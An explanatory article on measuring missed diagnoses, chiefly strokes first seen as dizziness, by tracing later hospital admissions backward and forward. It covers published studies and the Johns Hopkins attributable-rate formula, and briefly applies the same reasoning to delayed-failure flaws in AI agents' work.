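# Using later patient outcomes to detect missed diagnoses, and the same method for work by AI agents

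## Why a missed diagnosis is hard to see when the patient leaves

A diagnostic error is, roughly, a failure to work out in time what is wrong with a patient, or to tell the patient. These errors are hard to count, so some researchers use what happens to patients afterwards, such as a return to hospital, a new diagnosis or a death, as evidence about the first visit. The best-studied example is dizziness that a doctor attributes to the inner ear when it is the first sign of a stroke.

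Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with dizziness that began that morning. She has no weakness, her speech is clear, and a CT scan of her head looks normal. The doctor diagnoses a harmless inner-ear disorder, and she goes home already feeling a little better. Nine days later, an ambulance takes her to a different hospital with a large stroke in the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement and balance. This case is invented but not unusual, and Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018) use a similar patient to explain their method in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*.

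The diagnosis was reasonable on the day she left, because stroke accounts for only about 3 to 5 percent of emergency visits for dizziness. Strokes in the posterior circulation, the arteries that feed the brainstem and cerebellum, can cause dizziness without a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech. The case report *Recurrent brief positional vertigo* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man whose attacks came on mostly when he lay down, got up or turned over in bed, the classic pattern of a benign inner-ear complaint. He had had a cerebellar stroke, but his neurological examination was normal and his CT scan showed nothing obvious. His doctors admitted him, though a doctor who sent him home could have cited both results as justification.

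A clean CT scan does not rule out a stroke. *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness and vertigo* (Seetge and Tarnutzer, 2026) cites studies in which plain CT detected between 7 and 28.5 percent of strokes in dizzy patients. MRI does much better but still misses about one in five. Trained clinicians can improve on this with structured bedside tests of eye movements and balance, so many of these errors are avoidable. But if a doctor doesn't do those tests, or misreads them, the visit looks like any other for an inner-ear problem, and the doctor may not notice the error. The patient is even less likely to notice it, because the diagnosis fits her symptoms, and if the blockage clears by itself she recovers, as people with inner-ear trouble usually do.

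According to *Acute vertigo* (Kaski, 2025), doctors at first miss up to 35 percent of posterior strokes with dizziness. One population study cited by Seetge and Tarnutzer found that doctors missed 44 percent when dizziness or imbalance was the only symptom.

Emergency doctors may not learn from experience how often they miss strokes, because few of the patients they misdiagnose come back to them. *The Diagnostic Performance Feedback "Calibration Gap"* (Omron, Kotwal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a typical full-time emergency doctor, who sees about 3,000 dizzy patients in a decade, 120 of whom are having a stroke. The doctor recognises 70 of the strokes and misses 50. About 10 of the 50 missed patients return to a hospital with a major stroke within 90 days, 6 of them to the same hospital and 1 while the same doctor is on shift. The doctor therefore remembers 70 successes and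 one failure, and believes that he or she catches 99 percent of such strokes when the true figure is about 60 percent.

This calculation multiplies rough estimates, and nobody followed an actual doctor for ten years. Omron and colleagues say that the precise miss rate is unknown. The last step also looks too strict, since colleagues talk to each other, but this makes little difference. A doctor who heard about all six patients who returned to the same hospital would still count 70 successes in 76, or 92 percent.

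In *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed clinicians at two emergency departments and found that the clinicians had no systematic way to learn what happened to their patients. One physician carried a pocket list with room for a couple of patients per shift, and another gave older patients a personal telephone number.

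### Error, process failure and harm

Three different things may have gone wrong in the dizzy woman's case. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines diagnostic error as the failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem or to convey that explanation to the patient. The committee behind the report deliberately set no time limit for "timely", because a reasonable delay for one disease can be disastrous for another. The definition doesn't require fault, so a conscientious doctor who follows every guideline and reaches the wrong answer has still made a diagnostic error.

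A process failure is a defect in the work of diagnosis, such as a question the doctor did not ask, a test nobody ordered or a misread scan. It does not always lead to a diagnostic error. If a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray but the family doctor notices it, the patient still gets the right diagnosis, and the committee calls this a near miss. Misdiagnosis-related harm is injury that results from a missed, delayed or wrong diagnosis. Many errors cause no harm, because many patients recover whatever diagnosis they receive.

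Failures of diagnostic reasoning, diagnostic errors and harm do not always occur together. In a study by Zwaan and colleagues (2012), four internists reviewed 247 records of patients with shortness of breath. They found failures of diagnostic reasoning in 66 percent of cases, diagnostic errors in 13.8 percent and harm in 11.3 percent. In 4 percent of cases, there was a diagnostic error but no failure of reasoning.

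The error was complete when the dizzy woman left with the wrong explanation. The harm came on day nine, to the extent that earlier treatment would have prevented her stroke. Whether there was also a process failure depends on what the doctor did at the bedside, which can't be determined from the later stroke.

Not everyone accepts the Academy's definition. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists five widely used definitions. The main alternative, from Singh and colleagues, counts an error only where someone missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis on the evidence available at the time. The choice of definition matters a good deal for methods that rely on later outcomes, because a stroke on day nine is direct evidence that the inner-ear diagnosis was inaccurate, but only indirect evidence that a better diagnosis was possible at the time.

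### The record of the first visit

Having an experienced doctor read the record of the first visit is the obvious way to check for a missed diagnosis, but it is a weak test of any particular visit. Researchers have long used such reviews, and some of the best-known numbers are based on them, including an estimate by Singh and colleagues (2014) that about 12 million American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year.

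A missed diagnosis is hard to see partly because doctors seldom write down which alternatives they considered or why they dropped them. Reviewers also disagree about what the records show. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In a large study of hospital records from Utah and Colorado, reviewers reached a kappa of about 0.4 on whether care had injured the patient, and only about 0.2 on whether negligence was involved. Those questions are broader than diagnosis, but they call for the same sort of judgement. Agreement rises to around 0.8 when reviewers use explicit written criteria instead of their overall impression, but criteria can't make up for facts missing from the record.

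Knowing a patient's outcome can also change how doctors judge the care. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent written cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. The doctors were randomly assigned to read that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88 percent judged the care adequate after a good outcome, 84 percent when told no outcome, and 44 percent after a bad one, although the care described was identical.

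This is outcome bias, in which knowing the result affects how people judge the decision. Hindsight bias, the related tendency to think that one would have seen the result coming, also appeared. Doctors who had read of the bad outcome put its likelihood at 32 percent, compared with 15 percent among those who had read no outcome. Neither bias appeared in a headache case in which the care was excellent, so hindsight may distort judgment most when the care was open to question, which is also when a reviewer's verdict matters most. In the experiment in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), 62 supervisors similarly gave trainees' decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly.

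The most awkward problem, which Liberman and Newman-Toker stress, is that the findings a reviewer would need are missing most often from the records where errors occur. This could happen because a doctor who knows which eye movements point to the brain rather than the inner ear will look for them, write them down, and probably get the diagnosis right, while a doctor who doesn't know will leave them out of both the examination and the notes. The reviewer then reads a record that describes a straightforward inner-ear patient and reasonably agrees with the diagnosis.

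Thin, selectively incomplete records therefore lead reviewers to overlook errors, while knowing that the outcome was bad leads them to find fault too readily. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

### The weeks after a minor stroke

For stroke, at least, a missed diagnosis is easier to detect later because the disease follows a rough timetable. A transient ischaemic attack, or TIA, is a blockage in a blood vessel of the brain that clears before it does lasting damage, so the symptoms pass. A minor stroke leaves a small injury and mild symptoms. In both cases, the cause of the blockage often remains, such as a narrowed artery, a tear in an artery wall, or a heart that keeps producing clots. Another clot may then follow and lodge where it does more harm.

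According to Liberman and Newman-Toker, the risk of a major stroke without treatment rises sharply in the first 30 days and tapers off by about day 90. Fewer than one patient in five has a major stroke in that time. Doctors who recognise the warning can prescribe drugs that make clots less likely. A patient who went home with an inner-ear diagnosis doesn't get these drugs and doesn't know about the risk.

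Inner-ear disorders do not cause strokes. If all of these patients had an inner-ear disorder, they would have strokes about as often as similar people who had never been dizzy, and at no particular time. If their strokes instead cluster in the first few weeks after the visit and then become less frequent, as they do after a TIA, the natural explanation is that some of the patients had come in with a TIA or minor stroke.

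The timing of later illness is stronger evidence of missed diagnoses than the total number of cases. Seetge and Tarnutzer cite a follow-up study in which patients sent home with dizziness had twice the usual risk of stroke or heart disease over three years. Dizzy patients may have worse arteries, but that would raise their risk for years and would not by itself produce a burst of cases in the first month. With diabetes or high blood pressure, the danger from a missed diagnosis is steady or grows slowly, so there is no early burst to find.

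### A small calculation

The index visit is the first visit, whose diagnosis is in question. The outcome event is the later event used as evidence about that diagnosis, here a hospital admission for stroke within 90 days. The base rate is the rate at which outcome events would occur if no diagnosis had been missed.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients who go home from index visits with an inner-ear diagnosis, 200 actually had a TIA or minor stroke. Of those 200, 15 percent go on to have a major stroke. The base rate is 1 in 1,000. These numbers are made up, except for the 15 percent, which follows Omron and colleagues' figure of 15 to 20 percent for the risk after a missed TIA.

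| What the patient had at the index visit | Stroke admission within 90 days | No stroke admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA or minor stroke (missed) | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Inner-ear disorder (correct diagnosis) | 10 | 9,790 | 9,800 |
| All patients | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

If every stroke admission is treated as a flag for a diagnostic error, 30 of the 40 flagged patients really had the wrong diagnosis. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are errors, is therefore 75 percent. The sensitivity, the share of all errors that are flagged, is 30 out of 200, or 15 percent. The method misses most errors because most patients with a missed TIA don't go on to have a stroke. Liberman and Newman-Toker similarly estimate that there are at least five errors of this kind for every harm.

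The base rate of stroke affects the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. In an older population with a base rate of 3 in 1,000, about 30 of the correctly diagnosed patients would have a stroke by coincidence. The positive predictive value would fall to about 50 percent, while sensitivity would stay at 15 percent.

In practice, a hospital sees only the bottom row of the table, and only if patients return to that hospital. It has to infer the rows above. SPADE, a statistical method from Liberman and Newman-Toker, traces stroke patients back to their earlier visits and discharged patients forward to later strokes. Electronic triggers flag suspicious records for a human reviewer to read.

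The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a multi-step task with tools such as a code editor or a web browser and then hands over the result. Someone inspects the work, accepts it and moves on. If the work has a flaw that the inspection could not reveal, such as a bug in a piece of code, it may cause trouble only weeks later, for a person who has no particular reason to trace it back to the agent.

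## Looking back from the disease to earlier visits

The diagnosis of a major stroke is seldom in doubt once the patient is in hospital, so a researcher who wants to find missed strokes can start with these patients and search their records for an emergency visit, days or weeks earlier, that ended with a diagnosis of something harmless. Epidemiologists would call this look-back design a case–control study, because the researcher begins with people who have the disease and looks for things that happened to them more often than to other people. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend it when researchers know little about how doctors miss a particular disease, because it can turn up symptoms that nobody had suspected.

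The researcher first collects every admission for the disease over a year or more. She then searches a fixed period before each admission, often 30 days, for treat-and-release visits, which are emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. She sorts these visits by diagnosis and compares how often each diagnosis occurs with how often she would expect it if the visits were unrelated to the disease. She then plots the visits by the number of days before admission.

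The comparison accounts for coincidental visits, such as one for a sprained ankle three weeks before a stroke. The plot is a further check, because only visits for early symptoms of a stroke should cluster just before the stroke.

### Missed strokes in nine US states

*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) is the standard example. It used billing records from nine US states where researchers can link a patient's emergency visits to later hospital admissions. Of 198,819 stroke admissions in 2009, 187,188 had usable records, from 1,016 hospitals. The researchers looked back 30 days from each admission and found 28,248 treat-and-release visits by adults.

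In 4,439 of these visits, the doctor had correctly diagnosed a stroke or a related disease. The researchers called the other 23,809 visits "potential" missed strokes, equal to 12.7 percent of stroke admissions. They reserved "probable" for patients who had gone home with a diagnosis of dizziness or headache, because doctors often miss strokes that begin with these symptoms. There were 2,243 such patients, or 1.2 percent of admissions. The United States has about 1.3 million strokes and TIAs a year, so the two percentages imply between 15,000 and 165,000 missed cases annually.

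That range is very wide, and the upper end is probably too high even as an upper bound. The 12.7 percent figure is based on visits, so a patient who went home three times counts three times, while the 1.2 percent figure is based on patients. The 23,809 visits also appear to include 1,339 in which the doctor had diagnosed a TIA. Sending those patients home may have been a mistake, but the diagnosis was not obviously wrong.

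The comparison of observed with expected visits takes the expected share to be each diagnosis's share of all treat-and-release visits, whether or not a stroke followed.

| Diagnosis at the earlier visit | Visits | Share of visits before a stroke admission | Expected share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or related disease | 4,439 | 15.7% | 0.1% | 157 |
| Dizziness | 1,036 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 2.4 |
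| Headache, including migraine | 1,450 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 1.9 |
| Back problems | 677 | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.8 |
| Abdominal pain | 647 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 19,999 | 70.8% | 88.2% | 0.8 |

Dizziness and headache are over-represented, as the researchers had predicted. Back and abdominal pain, chosen as negative controls because strokes rarely cause them, are not. However, the ratios compare shares of a total, so a large share for one diagnosis lowers the others. Leaving out the visits with a correct stroke diagnosis raises the ratio to about 2.8 for dizziness and about 0.9 for back problems.

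Some of the "probable" missed strokes may be coincidences, because the researchers did not subtract the dizziness and headache visits that would be expected without a stroke. If the 23,809 potential misses had contained the ordinary mix of complaints, about 1,000 would have been for dizziness or headache. The actual number was 2,486 (more than 2,243, because some patients went twice). By this rough estimate, up to 40 percent of the "probable" missed strokes could be coincidences.

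The timing suggests that the true proportion is lower. Most of the dizziness and headache visits took place in the last few days before the admission, and the risk was highest in the first 48 hours after the patient went home. After a TIA or minor stroke, about three-quarters of the 30-day risk of a major stroke also falls in the first week. The visits for back and abdominal pain were spread evenly over the 30 days.

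Visits in the "everything else" group also clustered before the stroke, even though the group as a whole was under-represented. The group mixes many complaints, so its overall ratio can hide a smaller number of real misses. For example, Newman-Toker and colleagues mention that a doctor might diagnose gastroenteritis in a patient who turns out to have a cerebellar stroke. The 1.2 percent figure therefore leaves out some missed strokes and includes some coincidences.

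The type of stroke matched the earlier symptom reasonably well. Among patients who were sent home with a dizziness diagnosis and later returned with a stroke or TIA, 94 percent had a blocked artery (an ischaemic stroke or a TIA) and 6 percent had bleeding in or around the brain. Among those sent home with a headache diagnosis, 27 percent had bleeding. Doctors would expect this pattern if the earlier symptoms came from the stroke, because bleeding tends to cause headache.

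### Which stroke patients had an earlier visit

Newman-Toker and colleagues also compared the stroke patients with one another, adjusting for several characteristics. Of the patient characteristics, age made the largest difference. Nearly 4 percent of stroke patients aged 18 to 44 had a probable missed diagnosis, compared with 0.6 percent of those aged 75 or over, and the adjusted odds for the oldest group were about a fifth of those for the youngest. Men had 25 percent lower odds than women. Compared with white patients, the odds were 18 percent higher for Black patients, 29 percent higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 30 percent higher for Hispanic patients. Patients with private insurance had higher odds than those on Medicare or Medicaid, the public programmes mainly for older and poorer people, but income made no difference.

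The odds of a missed stroke were 45 percent higher at non-teaching hospitals than at teaching hospitals, and 57 percent higher at emergency departments with few patients than at those with many. Crowding on the day had no clear effect. The share of emergency patients admitted that day had the largest odds ratio of any factor, with the odds of a missed stroke more than six times as high on days in the lowest fifth as on days in the highest. Some of this difference is nearly automatic, since a hospital that admits fewer people sends more of them home, including more of those with strokes.

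These odds don't directly measure how well doctors treat each group. Harmless headaches and dizziness are more common in women, as the researchers point out, so more women will have had a visit for an unrelated headache shortly before a stroke. The same is probably true of headaches in younger adults. Doctors may also be right to think a stroke is less likely in a 30-year-old, and still miss a larger share of the strokes that 30-year-olds have. Nobody read the patients' charts for this study, so it can't distinguish poor care from hard cases.

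### Setting the expected frequency

The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Newman-Toker and colleagues used everyone who had gone home from an emergency department, which is simple but not ideal, because stroke patients are much older than the average emergency patient. Headaches probably account for a smaller share of visits among older patients than younger ones. If so, the expected share of headache visits is too high for stroke patients, and the true ratio is above 1.9. The error probably goes the other way for dizziness, which is a more common complaint in old age. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the comparison group to the stroke patients by age and other illnesses, but they can match only on what the records contain.

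Another approach compares patients with themselves. UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed* describes how emergency physicians there did this with Medicare billing records. They counted how often people with heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular emergencies had gone home from an emergency department shortly before their admission. They then looked further back, before the emergency could have begun, to see how often the same people ordinarily made such visits. Chronic illness, anxiety about health and living near a hospital affect how often a person visits, but they affect both periods alike.

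According to ACDIS's *Cardiovascular emergency diagnoses rarely missed on discharge, JAMA study says*, the physicians searched the 45 days before each admission and subtracted the expected number of discharges from the observed number. They then divided this excess by the sum of the admissions and the excess. Suppose 1,000 stroke patients had 90 treat-and-release visits in the 45 days before admission and, judging by their earlier months, 50 of those would have happened anyway. The excess is 40, and the share of missed opportunities is 40 out of 1,040, or 3.8 percent.

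With this approach, the researcher doesn't need to decide in advance which symptoms a missed stroke can cause. But it assumes that the patients would have kept visiting at their usual rate if the emergency had not been developing. That may be wrong for people whose health was already getting worse. Their visits would have risen anyway, so the excess would look larger than it was.

### Finding when visits begin to rise

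A fixed window of 30 or 45 days is also partly a guess. One that is too short excludes some of the earliest missed diagnoses, and one that is too long includes more coincidental visits. Strokes develop over days or weeks, but tuberculosis can cause a cough for months before anyone identifies it. Liberman and Newman-Toker concede that such slow diseases need a more complex analysis than basic SPADE.

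In *A comprehensive framework to estimate the frequency, duration, and risk factors* (2023), Miller, Cavanaugh and colleagues estimate the window from the data. They used claims from Americans with employer-sponsored insurance and counted, for each day before the diagnosis, the visits that could have been related to the disease. For tuberculosis, these included visits for a cough or fever, visits that ended in a diagnosis of pneumonia or bronchitis, and visits with a related test or finding, such as a chest X-ray. They went back 180 days for stroke and heart attack and a year for tuberculosis.

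For most of that time, the daily count is flat or rises slowly. Shortly before the diagnosis, it climbs steeply. The change point is the day the climb begins. Researchers can find it by fitting a straight line to the earlier period and a curve to the later one, trying every possible day as the join, and keeping the day that gives the best fit. They can also look for the day after which the counts stay above the range that the straight line predicts. Miller and colleagues tried three methods and chose the one that seemed to suit each disease best, so the choice involves judgement.

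They then extended the straight line up to the day of diagnosis, as an estimate of the visits that would have occurred without the disease. If *y* is the number of related visits on a given day and *ŷ* is the number on the line, the estimated number of missed opportunities that day is

*m* = *y* − *ŷ*

The patients again serve as their own controls, but the line allows for a gradual rise in visits, which a plain average of earlier months would not.

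The subtraction gives a number of visits, not patients. If there were 300 related visits ten days before diagnosis and the line predicts 200, about 100 were missed opportunities, but the claims don't show which 100. Miller and colleagues therefore had a computer pick 100 of the 300 at random and do the same for each of the other days in the window. The computer then counted the different patients it had picked and calculated how long each had waited for a diagnosis. They repeated this 1,000 times and summarised the results.

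The answer depends on whether a few patients made several of the excess visits each or many patients made one each. The researchers ran one version of the simulation that favoured patients already picked and another that avoided them. The ranges below come mostly from these two versions.

| | Stroke | Heart attack | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 367,768 | 359,625 | 2,073 |
| Change point, days before diagnosis | 39 | 40 | 114 |
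| Estimated missed opportunities (visits) | 41,577 | 117,344 | 6,444 |
| Share of related visits in the window | 61% | 46% | 58% |
| Patients with at least one missed opportunity | 6.9–8.3% | 18.0–24.1% | 63.9–82.3% |
| Average delay among those patients, in days | 6.7–7.6 | 6.7–8.2 | 34–44 |

The paper's abstract gives a lower range for heart attack patients, 16.0 to 21.3 percent. In any case, about 39 to 54 percent of the related visits in the window would be expected even without the disease, so counting all related visits as errors would greatly overstate the number of errors.

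Most of the missed opportunities were outside the emergency department. For stroke, about 62 percent were in outpatient clinics and 33 percent in emergency departments. For heart attack, the outpatient share was about 76 percent. A look-back limited to emergency visits leaves out all those clinic visits. The emergency share of the 41,577 missed opportunities for stroke is about 13,700 visits, or 3.7 for every 100 stroke patients. That is between the 1.2 and 12.7 percent from the nine states. The two groups of patients differ, so this is only a loose check, but it suggests that 1.2 percent was too low and 12.7 percent too high.

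The confidence intervals in this study are much too narrow. For stroke, one version of the simulation gives an interval of 7.43 to 7.48 percent of patients, which reflects only the random picking of visits. The differences between versions are many times larger than that interval, and so are the effects of other choices. When Miller and colleagues counted every visit instead of only those with a related diagnosis, the estimated number of missed opportunities rose more than fivefold for stroke and by about half for heart attack and tuberculosis.

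Some of the additional stroke visits may be genuine misses recorded under diagnoses that were not on the researchers' list. Others may be for high blood pressure or other conditions that lead to strokes, before there was a stroke to diagnose. The same check made little difference in a study of whooping cough, *The incidence, duration, risk factors, and age-based variation of missed opportunities*. Counting all visits gave an estimated 46.4 percent of patients with a missed opportunity, only slightly above the main estimate. The list of related diagnoses evidently matters much more for stroke. Miller and colleagues also stress that a competent doctor could not necessarily have made the diagnosis at an excess visit.

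### The share of patients and the risk of going home

All of these estimates begin with people who turned out to have the disease. They can show which complaints tend to precede a late diagnosis, and roughly what share of patients had an earlier visit at which someone might have caught the disease, but they can't give the risk that a person who goes home with one of those complaints today has it.

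*Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department* (Sharp, Baecker and colleagues, 2021) used records from 2009 to 2017 at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, which both insures its patients and runs hospitals. The researchers looked back 30 days from 44,473 admissions for heart attack and found 2,874 emergency department visits in which the patient was treated and sent home. Two diagnoses that could plausibly reflect a missed heart attack were more common than expected at these visits, chest pain by 9.8 percentage points and shortness of breath by 3.4. The researchers counted 574 probable missed heart attacks, or 1.3 percent of the heart attack admissions. If the excess rates are shares of the 2,874 visits, they amount to only about 380 visits, so the 574 probably include some visits that were unrelated to the later heart attack.

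Sharp and colleagues also followed everyone who had gone home with chest pain or shortness of breath. Of these 325,088 discharges, 508, or about 1 in 640, led to an admission for heart attack within 30 days. The 1.3 percent from the look-back is much higher, but it is a share of heart attacks rather than of discharges. They estimate that such cases amount to about 10,000 potentially preventable harms a year in the United States, but warn that the low rate may make them hard to reduce, since a doctor would have to do something different for hundreds of patients to help one.

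No one could have told how low that rate was from the look-back figure alone. For example, two hospitals might each admit 100 stroke patients in a year, 4 of whom had recently been sent home with a dizziness diagnosis. If the first hospital sent home 400 dizzy patients in all and the second sent home 4,000, the look-back result is 4 percent at both, but a dizzy patient sent home from the first is ten times as likely to return with a stroke. A researcher can find this difference only by counting the dizzy patients who went home and stayed well, and a sample of stroke admissions doesn't include them.

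## Following discharged patients forward and subtracting the base rate

The look-forward design starts with a diagnosis that might hide a missed disease, such as benign dizziness. A researcher collects every treat-and-release visit that ended with that diagnosis, including those of the great majority of patients who stayed well. She links the patients to later hospital admissions and records the day of each stroke. She then compares the stroke rate in the first few weeks after the visit with the rate several months later, when a TIA missed at that visit should have little effect on it.

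Epidemiologists call this a cohort study. Liberman and Newman-Toker use it to test a suspicion raised by a look-back study. The late rate serves as the base rate. Subtracting it from the early rate gives the attributable rate, which estimates how many early strokes occurred beyond those expected by coincidence.

### Four groups of dizzy patients

Kim, Fullerton and Johnston (2011), in *Risk of vascular events in emergency department patients discharged home*, followed 31,159 adults sent home from Californian emergency departments with a main diagnosis of dizziness or vertigo in the first half of 2005. They linked the visits to statewide hospital records and national death records. Within 180 days, 0.63 percent of the patients were hospitalized with a stroke or died of one. The rate was 30.2 per 10,000 patients in the first month and 6.5 per 10,000 a month after that. The first month's excess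 was about 24 per 10,000, or about 74 strokes in the whole group.

The abstract gives the risk of stroke in the first month as less than 1 in 500, but 30.2 per 10,000 is about 1 in 330. The higher figure is probably right, because one month at 30.2 and five months at 6.5 a month add up to 62.7 per 10,000, which matches the 180-day figure. Orwig (2011), an emergency medicine resident who appraised the paper, notes that it had no control group and left out patients whom the hospital admitted or transferred. Because of that exclusion, the results apply only to people whom doctors thought safe to send home, which is the group that matters here.

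Atzema, Grewal and colleagues (2016), in *Outcomes among patients discharged from the emergency department*, used a control group. They studied 41,794 adults who went home from Ontario emergency departments between 2006 and 2011 with a diagnosis of an inner-ear disorder. Within 30 days, 76 of them (0.18 percent) were in hospital with a stroke. For controls, the researchers used patients with renal colic (kidney stone pain) and matched them to the inner-ear patients on recorded characteristics.

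Seetge and Tarnutzer report that the dizzy patients' risk of stroke in the first seven days was about 50 times that of the controls. That ratio must have been based on very few strokes among the controls, because even if all 76 strokes had happened in the first week, a fiftieth of them would be one or two. The absolute risk, about 1 in 550 over a month, is more useful to a patient.

A second analysis of Ontario patients provides enough data to calculate a late rate. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imaging guidelines not followed strokes missed* describes two groups that add up to the same 41,794 people, split by whether they had a CT scan at the first visit. Of those who had a scan, 0.29 percent had a stroke within 30 days, 0.41 percent within 90 days and 0.60 percent within a year. For those who did not have a scan, the figures were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.36 percent. (The article's table labels the last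 two periods 60 and 90 days, but its text gives 90 and 365, and one group's median of 105 days to stroke fits only the longer follow-up.) Together, the two groups had about 75 strokes by day 30, 27 more by day 90 and 70 in the rest of the year. Those last 70 strokes amount to about 1.8 per 10,000 patients every 30 days.

Kerber, Zahuranec and colleagues (2014), in *Stroke Risk after Nonstroke Emergency Department Dizziness Presentations*, studied far fewer people but checked them more carefully. Research staff screened the triage logs of every adult emergency department in one Texas county, and neurologists confirmed each later stroke. Of 1,245 patients aged 45 or over, 7 had a stroke within 30 days, 6 of them in the first two days. Nobody had one between day 31 and day 90, and 8 had one later. About one patient in nine was admitted to hospital at the first visit, so not all of the patients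 had been discharged.

The largest and most recent study, *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge* (Kerber, Sangha and colleagues, 2026), followed 77,315 patients for 30 days after they went home from 13 Kaiser Permanente medical centres in Southern California between 2016 and 2020. There were 94 stroke admissions, or about 1 in 830 patients. In 33 cases, or about 1 in 2,500 patients, the patient died or left hospital for a nursing facility, a hospice or similar care.

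| Study | Place | Patients | Strokes in the first 30 days, per 10,000 | Later strokes per 30 days, per 10,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | California | 31,159 | 30 | 6.5 | 24 |
| Atzema and colleagues | Ontario | 41,794 | 18 | about 1.8 | about 16 |
| Kerber and colleagues (2014) | Texas | 1,245 | 56 | about 9 | about 47 |
| Kerber and colleagues (2026) | Southern California | 77,315 | 12 | no follow-up | – |

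The later rates for Ontario and Texas are rough calculations from the published percentages. The Texas result is very uncertain because it depends on only seven early strokes. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the first month runs from 27 to 118 per 10,000. The Texas patients were also older, because the study excluded anyone under 45. Still, in all three studies with longer follow-up, the early rate is several times the later one.

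These risks are much lower than the 5.5 percent in a recent systematic review, *Dizziness in the emergency department and risk of stroke* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That figure, pooled from 21 studies, is the share of dizzy emergency patients who were having a stroke at the time of the visit, including strokes that doctors recognised. For patients with dizziness and no other neurological signs, the pooled figure was 13.9 percent. The review does not estimate how many patients have a stroke after going home.

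The review's estimates also depend heavily on how researchers looked for strokes. Studies that relied on diagnosis codes found strokes in 2.4 percent of dizzy patients, while the two studies that gave everyone an MRI, with only 210 patients between them, found strokes in 24 percent. Look-forward studies are less affected because a stroke that puts someone in hospital is hard to overlook.

### The Johns Hopkins measure

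Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* sets out the look-forward comparison as a fixed procedure for emergency departments. It has four steps:

1. Over a period of 36 months, find each patient's first emergency discharge with a main diagnosis of benign dizziness. This covers both specific inner-ear disorders and dizziness with no stated cause. Let *N* be the number of these index visits.
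2. Count the index visits that a stroke admission to any hospital followed within 30 days. Call this number *E*, for early.
3. Count the index visits after which the patient's first stroke admission came on days 91 to 360. Call this number *L*, for late, and divide it by nine, because those 270 days contain nine periods of 30 days.
4. Convert both results to rates per 10,000 discharges and subtract the late rate from the early one.

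With the small corrections that Johns Hopkins adds, the formulas are

observed rate = 10,000 × (*E* + *α*) / (*N* + 1)

expected rate = 10,000 × (*L*/9 + *α*) / (*N* − *S* + 1 − 3*α*)

attributable rate = observed rate − expected rate

Here *S* is the number of patients who had a stroke in the first 90 days. The second formula excludes them because only a first stroke counts. The constant *α* is 0.001 and is included for hospitals with no strokes to count. It amounts to adding one imaginary patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stroke in every 30 days. The 3*α* comes from the three 30-day periods in the first 90 days.

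If a small department sends home 50 dizzy patients and none of them has a stroke, the constant makes both rates about 0.2 per 10,000 instead of zero, and the difference is still zero. In a large group, the constant has no visible effect. It doesn't make rates from small groups reliable, since a single early stroke among those 50 patients would give an observed rate of 196 per 10,000.

A patient who comes back dizzy within 360 days of an index visit does not count again. After that, another discharge for dizziness starts a new index visit, so one person can contribute at most four in 36 months. Without this rule, a patient discharged three times in a month who then had a stroke would add three visits and three strokes to the early count.

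The rule misses some cases. Suppose a patient goes home dizzy on day 0 and again on day 20, then has a stroke on day 40. A doctor could have caught it at the second visit, only 20 days earlier. But the rule counts days from the index visit on day 0, so the stroke falls in the gap between the early and late periods and the rule doesn't count it.

Johns Hopkins Medicine states that the measure has no exclusions, but its instructions leave out visits by patients who did not stay enrolled (presumably in the health plan that supplies the data) for the 360 days after the visit. Read literally, this removes patients who died during that period, including those who died of a stroke in the first month. A hospital would need to decide how to treat deaths before trusting the result.

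### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 20,000 index visits, there are 50 stroke admissions by day 30, 15 on days 31 to 90, and 90 on days 91 to 360.

The observed rate is 50.001 / 20,001, or 25.0 per 10,000. The 90 late strokes over nine periods average 10 per period. Excluding the 65 patients who had a stroke in the first 90 days, the expected rate is 10.001 / 19,936, or 5.0 per 10,000. The attributable rate is the difference, 20 per 10,000, or about 40 excess strokes among the 20,000 discharges. The number of wrong diagnoses would be several times higher than the number of excess strokes.

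Neither rate includes the 15 strokes on days 31 to 90. Johns Hopkins Medicine leaves this gap because the danger after a missed TIA fades gradually, and counting strokes from those weeks would distort the base rate. In the example, about 20 strokes would be expected over those 60 days at the late rate, so the 15 observed are no evidence that the danger lasted beyond day 30.

The late period is nine times as long as the early one because strokes are rare. If the true average is 10 strokes per 30 days, the count from a single 30-day period could easily be 5 or 16. Averaging over nine periods reduces the standard error of the base rate from about 3 strokes to about 1. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the count of 50 early strokes. If the counts vary as independent rare events do, the 95 percent interval for the excess is roughly 26 to 54 strokes.

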